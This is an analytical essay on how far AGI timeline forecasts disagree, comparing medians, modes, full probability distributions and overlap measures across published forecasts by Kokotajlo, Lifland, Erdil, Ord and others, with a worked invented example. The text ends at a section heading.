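# How much forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive: medians, whole distributions and fixed dates

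## What does an AGI timeline say, and what would it mean for two of them to disagree?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. There is no agreed test for AGI, and experts use the term for rather different things. Researchers, heads of AI companies and forecasters have nevertheless spent years estimating when such a system will arrive, because the answer affects what governments should prepare for, which safety research can finish in time, and whether a student should start a PhD. People in the field call such an estimate an "AI timeline".

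Strictly, an AGI timeline is one person's or group's probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated milestone. In conversation, people usually reduce it to a single year, so a forecaster who "has 2030" and another who "has 2045" seem to be fifteen years apart. Most people who name a year would admit that they are far from sure of it, and their actual belief is closer to a spread of probability over many years, with the named year somewhere inside it. Timelines are called "short" or "long", relative to others, when they centre earlier or later.

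### One forecaster's distribution

At the start of 2027, an invented forecaster named Ruth divides 100 percentage points of probability among future periods. She spreads each period's share evenly across it.

| Period | Ruth's chance of arrival in the period | Chance per year | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 2029–2030 | 16% | 8% | 26% |
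| 2031–2034 | 24% | 6% | 50% |
| 2035–2044 | 25% | 2.5% | 75% |
| 2045–2064 | 15% | 0.75% | 90% |
| 2065–2104 | 5% | 0.125% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | – | – |

The chance per year is Ruth's density, which shows how she spreads her probability over future years. The last column is her cumulative curve, a running total of that probability, which can never fall. It gives her probability that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030, which is 26%. The running total rises fastest where the density is highest, and each can be calculated from the other.

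Several single numbers can summarize the table, and they give different dates. Ruth's mode, the most likely time of arrival, is 2029–2030, yet she thinks it quite unlikely that the milestone will have arrived by the end of 2030. Her median, the date by which she gives the milestone a 50% chance, is the end of 2034. Her 10% date is the end of 2028 and her 90% date is the end of 2064. The 36 years between those two dates are her 80% interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the milestone doesn't arrive within it.

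The mean, or average date, causes the most trouble. Ruth gives 5% to "never", which might cover a permanent ban, the collapse of industrial civilisation, or a task that machines turn out to be unable to do. "Never" has no year to average, so her mean is undefined. The mean of the other 95% is about the start of 2040, five years after her median, but it is sensitive to distant dates. If Ruth moved the probability she gives to 2065–2104 two centuries later, this mean would rise by more than ten years and her median would not change.

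A median works better when a forecast includes "never", as long as the reader knows whether the forecaster counted it. A conditional median assumes that the milestone happens. Ruth's is mid-2034, almost the same as her ordinary median, which counts "never". If she raised "never" to 40% and reduced her other probabilities in proportion, her conditional median would still be mid-2034, but her ordinary median would be 2050.

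Newspapers have confused a forecast's mode, the single most likely year, with its median. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario built around the year they then thought most likely. When they released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, The Guardian, The Independent and others reported that the date had moved later. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, objected in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several articles had compared the old mode with a new median, or with the output of the new model run on median settings. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. It had since moved later, but part of the reported delay came from comparing two different statistics.

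Ruth's distribution is lopsided, with her 10% date six years before her median and her 90% date thirty years after it. Nearly all published timelines are skewed in the same direction, mainly because a milestone that AI has not yet reached can arrive very late but cannot arrive in the past. People also tend to be unsure by a factor more than by a fixed number of years. A guess of eight years, give or take a factor of two, ranges from four years to sixteen. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give another reason. They expect growth in computing power and in the human workforce behind AI to slow over time, which spreads the uncertainty over more calendar years.

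Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, collected many of these curves in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* and repeatedly found this shape, stretched by different amounts. Kokotajlo's curve there peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance that AGI arrives by then.

### Arrival of what?

A forecast date means little without a description of the event it refers to, and forecasters use several. Some milestones compare AI with the best human minds. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", a system that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee would, and can work alone on tasks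 lasting days or weeks. Its developer must also be able to run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

Forecasters can also define the milestone by the jobs AI could do. In 2023 Kokotajlo and two other forecasters gave their distributions for the year in which AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. "Transformative AI" is defined by its consequences. In the Forethought essay, Ord uses the term for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

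The forecasting site Metaculus has a four-part test for AGI that includes robotics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the test both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system that already does remote work well could fail. But the test doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insight, so a system might pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

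Dates for different milestones are therefore not directly comparable, even when one person gives both. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* puts Lifland's median for an "Automated Coder" in mid-2030 and his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about three years later. The Automated Coder milestone is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Without their labels, the two dates would look like a disagreement between forecasters, although both are Lifland's.

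The economic effects of AGI can also arrive later than the capability itself. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after the technology exists, or possibly even five.

The milestones also lack precise boundaries. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see plainly from below and plan for, though they cannot say which step took them into it. In February 2026 *Nature* published an argument that the best existing AI already counted as AGI. Ord sets a higher bar but grants that this is debatable. Readers convinced by the *Nature* piece can only forecast when stronger AI will arrive, since they think AGI already has.

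### The range of views

Amodei's forecasts are near the early end of the range. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was most likely to come in 2026–2027. Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI summit the next month forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's shorthand for powerful AI, "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". "Most likely" describes the mode of a distribution and "almost certainly no later than 2030" describes the cumulative probability by that year, presumably above 90%, but neither phrase gives a median.

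A year later, in the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei put 90% on reaching the country of geniuses within ten years and described one to two years, maybe three, as a 50/50 hunch. These are two points on a cumulative curve, with a median somewhere between 2027 and early 2029 and a 90% date around 2036. The tail is much longer than his 2025 wording suggests. But in the same conversation he also said 95% and 99% for the ten-year horizon, and professed very high conviction about "a few years", so his answers don't justify fitting a precise curve.

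In a later essay, Amodei writes that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the regular gains that come from more computing power, hold for another year or two. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he still spoke of "critical levels of capability" as being in the future, and wanted to slow down to gain an extra year or two before they arrive.

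Other well-known forecasters have later central estimates. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was 2030 at the start of 2026 and has since moved earlier. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 for the full automation of remote work. These are three different milestones, so some of the difference between the dates may not reflect disagreement.

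What counts as a long timeline has shifted. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, in April 2025 that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring" (Toner 2025). Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come in as little as 10 or 20 years, so preparation should begin at once. Their opponents saw no sign that it would come within 30 years and thought preparing for it was a waste of time. Toner recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. Erdil's timeline of twenty years would have counted as short then.

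The Metaculus forecast moved in the same direction. 80,000 Hours records a median about 50 years away in 2020; by February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, although both dates were two years later than they had been a year before. Views may have changed much less among people who don't follow AI closely. One reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon do their jobs. That is a single anecdote, but Toner's observation is about people who already argue about timelines, and it would be rash to extend it to experts in general.

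### Comparing two forecasters

Ruth's colleague Karl is forecasting the same milestone and expects it later. In the table, the "shared" column shows the smaller of their two figures for each period, and the gap is the difference between their running totals.

| Period | Ruth | Karl | Shared | Ruth, by end of period | Karl, by end of period | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 4% | 4% | 10% | 4% | 6 |
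| 2029–2030 | 16% | 6% | 6% | 26% | 10% | 16 |
| 2031–2034 | 24% | 18% | 18% | 50% | 28% | 22 |
| 2035–2044 | 25% | 22% | 22% | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| 2045–2064 | 15% | 25% | 15% | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| 2065–2104 | 5% | 15% | 5% | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| Never | 5% | 10% | 5% | – | – | – |

Ruth's median is the end of 2034 and Karl's is the end of 2044, ten years later. A journalist comparing those medians would put the two forecasters in opposite camps.

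Their distributions look much closer. If you draw the two densities on the same axes, most of the area under Ruth's curve also lies under Karl's. The shared column adds up to 75 of the 100 points, including the five they both give to "never", so their overlap is 0.75 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

Another way to compare Ruth and Karl is to pick a year and ask each of them how likely the milestone is by then. The difference between their answers is the fixed-date gap, which varies by year. It is 6 percentage points for the end of 2028, 25 for the end of 2044 and 5 for the end of 2104. Even the 6-point gap may matter more than it seems to, because Ruth's probability of arrival by the end of 2028 is two and a half times Karl's.

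## How far apart are the headline dates, and what do they leave out?

Forecasters keep changing their dates. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's changes are unusually well documented because Lifland went back through their old statements in January 2026 and published the medians on the AI Futures Project's blog. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. It reached 2027 in late 2022, stayed there for more than two years and then began moving to later years. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, fell to 2031 by April 2025 and then rose again.

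In the table, the difference is the number of years between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians. The ratio is Lifland's waiting time divided by Kokotajlo's, counting from the date of the forecast to the median. If a forecaster named only a year, the wait is counted to the middle of that year. The last row moves both January medians about a year and a half earlier, as the two forecasters did in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

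| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Difference | Waits in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years | 7.9 and 38.9 | 4.9 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years | 7.0 and 28.0 | 4.0 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years | 3.5 and 14.5 | 4.1 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years | 2.5 and 7.5 | 3.0 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years | 3.2 and 6.2 | 1.9 |
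| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years | 5.0 and 9.0 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 | 4 years | 3.2 and 7.2 | 2.3 |

The two now use "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Their older statements used looser terms, so the first rows are rough.

Between 2021 and April 2025, the gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians shrank from 31 years to three. Lifland's came down by 29 years, while Kokotajlo's shifted by one. Some of Lifland's reasons were about AI, such as faster progress on mathematics and general-knowledge tests than he had expected. He also thinks his mid-2024 revision came partly from spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines, which makes the convergence slightly weaker evidence. After April 2025, both forecasters moved to later dates that year and to earlier ones in 2026, staying about four years apart.

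The ratio of the waits has started to rise again, partly because the earlier date is getting closer. If two medians stay fixed, the difference between them stays the same, but the ratio of the waits grows as time passes. For example, if Kokotajlo kept his median at mid-2029 and Lifland kept his at mid-2033, their waits in mid-2028 would be one year and five years, a ratio of 5.

A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecasts told Lifland that the two were growing apart, as measured by the ratio of the time left until each median. Lifland didn't accept the ratio as a measure of how much the disagreement matters. If Kokotajlo's median were one day away and his own ten days away, he said, the ratio would be large, but they would still have much the same reasons for action. He didn't think the difference in years was the right measure either, because a one-year gap matters more when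 AGI is close than when it is a decade off. He wanted a measure between the two, and agreed that it was somewhat concerning that the gap in years had not closed.

### Erdil and Ord

Lifland and Kokotajlo are colleagues with fairly short timelines, so Erdil is a better test of whether the camps have converged. In a dialogue published in November 2023, his median for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs was about 40 years away, while Kokotajlo's was four. In a later comment on the dialogue, Erdil lowered his estimate to 30 years, mainly because AI revenue had grown faster than he expected. He didn't lower it further because he thought progress on long, independent tasks was still roughly on trend. In 2025 he gave 2045 for the full automation of remote work. By November 2026, when he debated Kokotajlo on a podcast, his median for "full automation" was 2040, according to Patel (2026), in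 *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

The difference between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts was 36 years in 2023 and is now about twelve, so two thirds of the gap has gone. It isn't clear that they have converged at all if we instead compare how many times longer Erdil expects to wait. In 2023 the ratio was 10. The current ratio depends on which of Kokotajlo's milestones we compare with Erdil's 2040, which was between thirteen and fourteen years away in November. Kokotajlo's August median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was then a little over two years away, which makes the ratio about 6. In the debate, he said that the full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, which makes the ratio about 13.

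That may be unfair to Erdil, who has made his date more than twenty years earlier. If both men had kept their 2023 dates, Kokotajlo's would now be one year away and Erdil's 37. Erdil needed a change that large to keep the ratio between their remaining waits close to what it was in 2023.

Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038 when he wrote his essay in early 2026, and it was still 2038 when he spoke to Wiblin (2026) that July. Kokotajlo's median came forward by about a year and a half in that time, so the gap between their medians grew, both in years and as a ratio. However, Ord's milestone is more demanding than Kokotajlo's, and it could take some time to get from one to the other.

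Some people outside both camps have quickly moved their dates earlier. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November he expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He wrote this shortly after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other reactions to that report, including a further timelines update from the AI Futures Project. He found many people reconsidering their dates and many others still sceptical.

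### What "2030" left out

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's headline date for AGI was 2030. In his essay for Forethought, Ord examined the distribution behind that date. It peaks in 2028, but the chance of AGI having arrived reaches 10% in 2027 and doesn't reach 90% until some time after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential term, which is perhaps the most useful way to show it to someone who works in government.

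| Presidential term | Chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in it | Chance by the end of the term |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Any later term | 24% | – |

The median falls in the second row. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, someone who heard "2030" and prepared only for that term had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. He also gave nearly as much probability to 2037 or later as to the term then under way, even though people think of him as a leading short-timelines forecaster.

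Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive, though Ord grants that this undersells the forecast. It undersells it by quite a lot, because Kokotajlo has a definite opinion about when the danger is greatest, even though his distribution has a long tail. He put 63% on the seven years to January 2033. His cumulative probability rose by about 12 percentage points a year between the end of 2028 and his median in December 2030, by about 6 points a year over the next two years, and by about 3 points a year in the term after that.

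Later updates moved the distribution toward earlier dates. The April update rested mainly on METR's time horizons, which measure AI by how long its coding tasks would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years of human work to one, because he was impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. If growth were a steady exponential, the second change alone would remove about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

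In August the AI Futures Project changed its methods more than its dates. It had come to distrust forecasts based only on time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. For the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was already 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

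All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. Their agreement is some evidence for those dates, but weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because he guessed the inputs to each method. The project's forecasters tried not to look at the results while they chose their numbers, but they admit they may still have leaned towards what they already believed.

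Since the August update, the project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this point. A forecaster who expects governments to intervene could agree with Kokotajlo about the technology and still name a much later year.

By November, Kokotajlo was saying that the full automation of AI research might come in 2027, 2028 or 2029, with 2027 slightly more likely than not. In the written introduction to the debate, Patel reported that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", which omits the uncertainty and refers to a more advanced milestone. Erdil said that a runaway improvement in AI software was perhaps 10–20% likely over the next three years. Patel reported this as around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, using the top of Erdil's range and a shorter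 deadline.

### The year in the title

The best-known misreading of an AI forecast is to take the year in the title of *AI 2027* as the team's median when they published it. Lifland explained the choice of year in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk. The team based the first draft, written in early 2024, on Kokotajlo's median at the time, which was 2027. Lifland wasn't quite certain whether that median had been for AGI or for superintelligence. By the time they published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They left the timing mostly alone because moving the scenario's events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Everyone on the team still considered 2027 the most likely single year, or close to it.

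So 2027 was originally one man's median, but by the end it was roughly everyone's mode. That was a defensible choice for a story, but few readers would guess it from the title. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to clear this up in a note they added to *AI 2027* in November 2025.

A critic can fairly complain that the title misled people. The authors knew the year was earlier than their medians, they wanted a wide audience, and the public remembered the number. In the AI Futures Project's post about the press coverage, Lifland answers that they were never confident in 2027 and emphasized their uncertainty several times in the scenario. He thinks the newspapers that reported a confident prediction got it wrong. He concedes that the comparison was tricky for journalists, because the authors "didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently".

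In the AXRP interview he defended this way of writing more generally. He said that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people something to disagree with and build on, and a story makes the prospect feel real to readers an abstract argument wouldn't reach. The authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look surer than they were. These are good reasons to write a concrete scenario, which has to be set in some year, but they don't explain why the authors didn't put the medians next to the title, which would have taken one sentence.

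The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo had become less sure of an early arrival, but they exaggerated how far his forecast had moved. His median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and his most likely year by only one, from 2027 to 2028. Comparing the 2027 of the title with his new median makes the delay look like about three and a half years. Several articles also took the dates on the project's model website for Kokotajlo's, when the default settings there were Lifland's, so part of the reported change was the difference between two people's forecasts. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's post, the authors wrote to each publication, and only one replied, denying that anything was wrong.

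In the Forethought essay, Ord writes that academics may hope people will take a named year as a median, but most people take it as the point after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He fears that if 2027 passes quietly, the public will write off the authors, and others who worry about AI, for a prediction they didn't make.

### "Could be soon" and "will probably take longer"

Ord thinks a substantial part of the dispute over timelines arises because people describe different parts of similar distributions and believe they disagree. Someone who worries about AI risk says the world could be transformed in just a few years, meaning that the chance is high enough to take seriously. A more cautious person replies that it is more likely to take ten to twenty years than just a few. Both are right on Ord's own distribution. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of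 arriving within five years, and his median is 2038.

He is surely right that the two statements are compatible, but people who accept both can still disagree, as Ruth and Karl do. Suppose "a few years" means 2027 to 2029 and "ten to twenty years" means 2037 to 2046. Ruth gives 18% to the first period and 21.5% to the second, while Karl gives 7% and about 20%. Both can say that AGI could come soon but is more likely to take ten to twenty years. Yet their medians are ten years apart, and Ruth's probability for the first period is more than twice Karl's.

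The same thing happens with real forecasters. Ord told Wiblin that transformative AI could well arrive before the end of the current presidential administration but probably won't. His 10% date was about three years away when he wrote his essay, close to the end of that term, so his probability was about 10%. At the start of 2026 Kokotajlo could have said the same about his own milestone, though he gave it a 28% chance, nearly three times Ord's figure.

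Kokotajlo would have rejected the cautious person's statement, even in early 2026. His distribution gave at most about 17% to the period ten to twenty years away, but 28% to the three years to January 2029. Ord's figures made the later period more likely.

By November the disagreement was easier to see. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of extremely rapid progress within three years and estimated that Kokotajlo would put it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects that once AI does the research, software improvements will build on each other and progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot, but Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence that a fixed stock of computing power can support this for long. According to Patel, they agreed that the difference in probability was not huge and that civilisation needs a plan either way.

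Kokotajlo and Lifland are perhaps the clearest example of a disagreement that wording doesn't explain. They have the same employer, use the same model, forecast the same milestone and publish whole distributions, yet their forecasts have been about four years apart in 2026. They differ over how far to trust the model. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder is close to the model's output, about a month earlier and a little more confident. Lifland sets his date later than the model's to allow for unnoticed mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. When the project's first model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger coding milestone, he also chose a later date, 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth.

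## How much do the distributions overlap, and does overlap amount to agreement?

Forecasters rarely give whole distributions for the same milestone, but Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra did so in their November 2023 dialogue, *AI Timelines*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked them when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and they argued about it in writing for three hours. The median was 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 40 for Erdil and 13 for Cotra, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

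All three have since revised their dates, but these older forecasts are still a good test case because everyone was answering the same question.

The dialogue opens with a graph of the three distributions. Habryka warned that it was very rough, especially in the early and late tails, and meant only to show the broad differences. Its curves partly overlap, even though Erdil's median is ten times as far away as Kokotajlo's.

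### Measuring the shared area

The "shared" column in Ruth and Karl's table measured their overlap period by period. For two continuous densities, p(t) and q(t), you take the lower of the two at every date and add up the results:

overlap = ∫ min(p(t), q(t)) dt

Statisticians more often quote the total variation distance, which is 1 minus the overlap. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasters give to the same statement about the arrival date. Ruth and Karl's distributions overlap by 0.75, so the two forecasters differ by at most 25 percentage points on any such statement. The overlap is the same whether you measure time in months, in years or on a logarithmic scale.

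Habryka's curves are pictures, so to calculate their overlap, the three-forecaster model replaces each one with a lognormal curve that starts in November 2023. In a lognormal curve, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so a wait of less than half the median is as likely as a wait of more than twice the median. Each curve has the forecaster's real median, and all three have a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale, so the 80% interval runs from the median wait divided by 3.6 to the median wait multiplied by 3.6.

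| Forecaster | Median wait | 80% interval in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 1.1 to 14 years |
| Cotra | 13 years | 3.6 to 47 years |
| Erdil | 40 years | 11 to 144 years |

Two such curves cross once, at the geometric mean of their medians. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's cross 12.6 years after the start, in mid-2036, which is also when their cumulative probabilities are furthest apart. The shared area consists of Erdil's probability before that date and Kokotajlo's probability after it. Each is 12.5%, so the overlap is 25%. In general, for medians m₁ and m₂ (the later one) and a common spread s,

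overlap = 2Φ(−ln(m₂/m₁) / 2s)

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve. The formula gives 56% for Kokotajlo and Cotra and 57% for Cotra and Erdil.

A guessing game makes these numbers easier to interpret. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between Kokotajlo's curve and Erdil's, draws an arrival date at random from the chosen curve, and tells you only the date. Your best strategy is to guess Kokotajlo for every date before mid-2036 and Erdil for every later one, and you will be right 87.5% of the time. With Kokotajlo's and Cotra's curves, the best strategy is right 72% of the time. If the two curves were identical, you could do no better than 50%.

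### Checking the model against the dialogue

The three forecasters also gave some probabilities in the text that don't fit the model perfectly. For AGI by 2027, Kokotajlo gave 50%, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%, while the model implies 12% for Cotra and 1% for Erdil over the first four years. "AGI" is a looser term than the remote-work milestone, but the mismatch is probably real, because Cotra separately gave the remote-work milestone about a 25% chance within three or four years.

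Erdil's curve was also wider than the model's at the late end. He gave a 33% chance that the milestone would take more than 75 years and a 20% chance that it would take more than 175, compared with the model's 26% and 7%. A spread of about 1.5 would fit his 6% and 33% figures, and his 20% figure implies slightly more. If Erdil's curve has a spread of 1.5 and Kokotajlo's stays at 1, their overlap rises from 25% to 35%. Erdil's later forecasts were similarly wide. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance within 10, which implies a spread of 1.3.

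Cotra's curve is harder to fit. She put 15% on a world that developed as slowly as Erdil's median scenario or more slowly, which is close to the model's 13% for waits of more than 40 years. The model's late tail is therefore about right for her, but its early tail is too thin. Her forecast for transformative AI the year before, in 2022, showed the opposite pattern. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* records it as 15% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. A lognormal curve with the same median and a spread of 1 would give about 20% by 2030 and 67% by 2050. No lognormal curve fits both sides of that median, because a spread narrow enough for the years before 2040 is much too narrow for the years after.

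A difference of a few percentage points in overlap means little. The post *what would your preferred state of the timelines discourse be?* recommends against making a distribution more precise than seems justified, and gives the example of a forecaster who can't say why the median should be 40 and not 50. Erdil's median was 40, which he described as the betting odds he would accept on intuition. If he had said 50, his overlap with Kokotajlo in the model would have been 21%. A fair summary is that neighbouring forecasters' distributions share more than half their area, and Kokotajlo's and Erdil's share between a fifth and two fifths.

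### Ord's argument for broad timelines

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord used the 2023 curves to argue that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He notes that clever, well-informed people from several fields have looked at the evidence and reached very different dates, drawing on insights that no single person is well placed to judge. To hold a narrow distribution, you would have to think it very unlikely that some of your equals understand the question better than you do, yet Ord points out that between equals this happens half the time.

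Ord then notes that individual forecasters are themselves unsure. Even Kokotajlo has an 80% interval of more than twenty years, and every estimate in Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates has one at least 50 years wide. The three curves from the dialogue have "a lot of overlap" despite their very different medians. If each expert is unsure, and the experts also differ from one another, the group as a whole must be more uncertain than its typical member. He thinks averaging the three curves would be a reasonable choice for a reader, and concludes that the right response to lasting disagreement among experts is a broad distribution.

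Ord writes in his essay that the experts' curves overlap a lot, and he advises readers to keep their own distributions broad. His description is fair for Cotra and either of the others, but it overstates the overlap between Kokotajlo and Erdil. In the three-forecaster model, Kokotajlo gives only a 1% chance that the milestone takes longer than Erdil's median, and Erdil gives only a 1% chance that it arrives by Kokotajlo's. Erdil's own figure for arrival by Kokotajlo's median is 6%, which is still very unlikely, whereas Kokotajlo thought it as likely as not.

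A reader who can't tell which expert is right should hold a broad forecast whether or not the experts are described as nearly agreeing, because their disagreement is enough to make the average wide. Suppose all three forecasters had been much surer of themselves, with a spread of 0.5 instead of the model's usual 1. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's distributions would then overlap by only 2%, which nobody would call near agreement, but the average of all three would still have an 80% interval of 3 to 52 years. With the usual spread, that interval is 2 to 76 years.

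The argument is weaker in assuming that the experts are equals. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay thought that Ord should have narrowed his distribution at least to something like Lifland's, because the sources behind the longer timelines are unreliable. That objection has less force than it seems to, since Ord's median was only about three years later than Lifland's when he published. But experts don't treat each other as equals. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra named one colleague as the person who had most often been right when the two of them disagreed, and gave his views the most weight. In a comment a little over a year later, she said she now deferred heavily to a different group, engineers and researchers with more hands-on experience of AI systems. She had good reasons for both choices, but if a thoughtful expert's ranking of other experts can change that much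 in a year, an outsider should hesitate before relying heavily on any one of them.

Averaging also treats each curve as a separate opinion. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the Forethought essay, said that taking other experts' views into account makes his distribution a bit wider and his median later. He usually reports something closer to the view he would have without them, to keep people from deferring to each other in a circle. If everyone instead published a curve already adjusted towards everyone else's, the curves would overlap more even though nobody had learned anything new about AI, and averaging them would count part of the disagreement twice.

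Ord writes that substantial disagreement remains among the experts. The model shows why overlapping curves don't mean that they agree, though a reader could easily infer this from the graph.

### Overlap from vagueness

In the formula, overlap depends on the distance between the medians divided by the spread. Two forecasters' overlap therefore increases if their medians move closer together or if they both become less sure. In the table, Kokotajlo's median stays at 4 years and Erdil's at 40, and only the spread, which is the same for both, changes.

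| Spread | Kokotajlo's 80% interval | Erdil's 80% interval | Overlap | Erdil's chance of arrival within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 to 8 years | 21 to 76 years | 2% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 1 to 14 years | 11 to 144 years | 25% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 7 months to 27 years | 6 to 273 years | 44% | 6% |
| 2 | 4 months to 52 years | 3 to 519 years | 56% | 12% |

Increasing the spread from 1 to 2 raises the overlap to 56%, the same as between Kokotajlo and Cotra in the original model. The overlap rises only because both men are less certain, since neither has changed his median or accepted any of the other's arguments. If two people had never thought about AI and spread their probability over the next five centuries because they had no better basis for a forecast, their distributions would overlap almost completely.

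A defender of overlap can reply that a less certain forecaster does contradict other people less, and the last column supports this. With a spread of 1, Erdil gives almost no chance of arrival by Kokotajlo's median date, and with a spread of 2 he gives it one chance in eight. If the milestone then arrived in year three, Erdil would be much less surprised with the wider spread.

Erdil also had reasons for being less sure. In the dialogue he said he was sceptical of arguments that lead to wild conclusions, and saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs. His example was an earlier report by Cotra, which used the computation done by evolution as an upper limit on what AGI might need. He had thought the limit was solid, but later realised that it needed a correction, because the only observers who can ask the question live on a planet where evolution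 succeeded. The correction turned out not to matter, but it could have, and he had missed it. A forecaster can reasonably widen a distribution after learning that his reasoning is fallible in this way, even if he has learned nothing new about AI.

So the reply is right about contradiction, but two forecasters' distributions can overlap by the same amount whether they have reached the same view or neither has much of a view. Overlap is better evidence of agreement when the distributions are narrow. If two distributions overlap by 56% and each has a spread of 0.5, their medians must be within a factor of 1.8 of each other. With a spread of 2, the medians can differ by a factor of 10.

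### The same curve for different reasons

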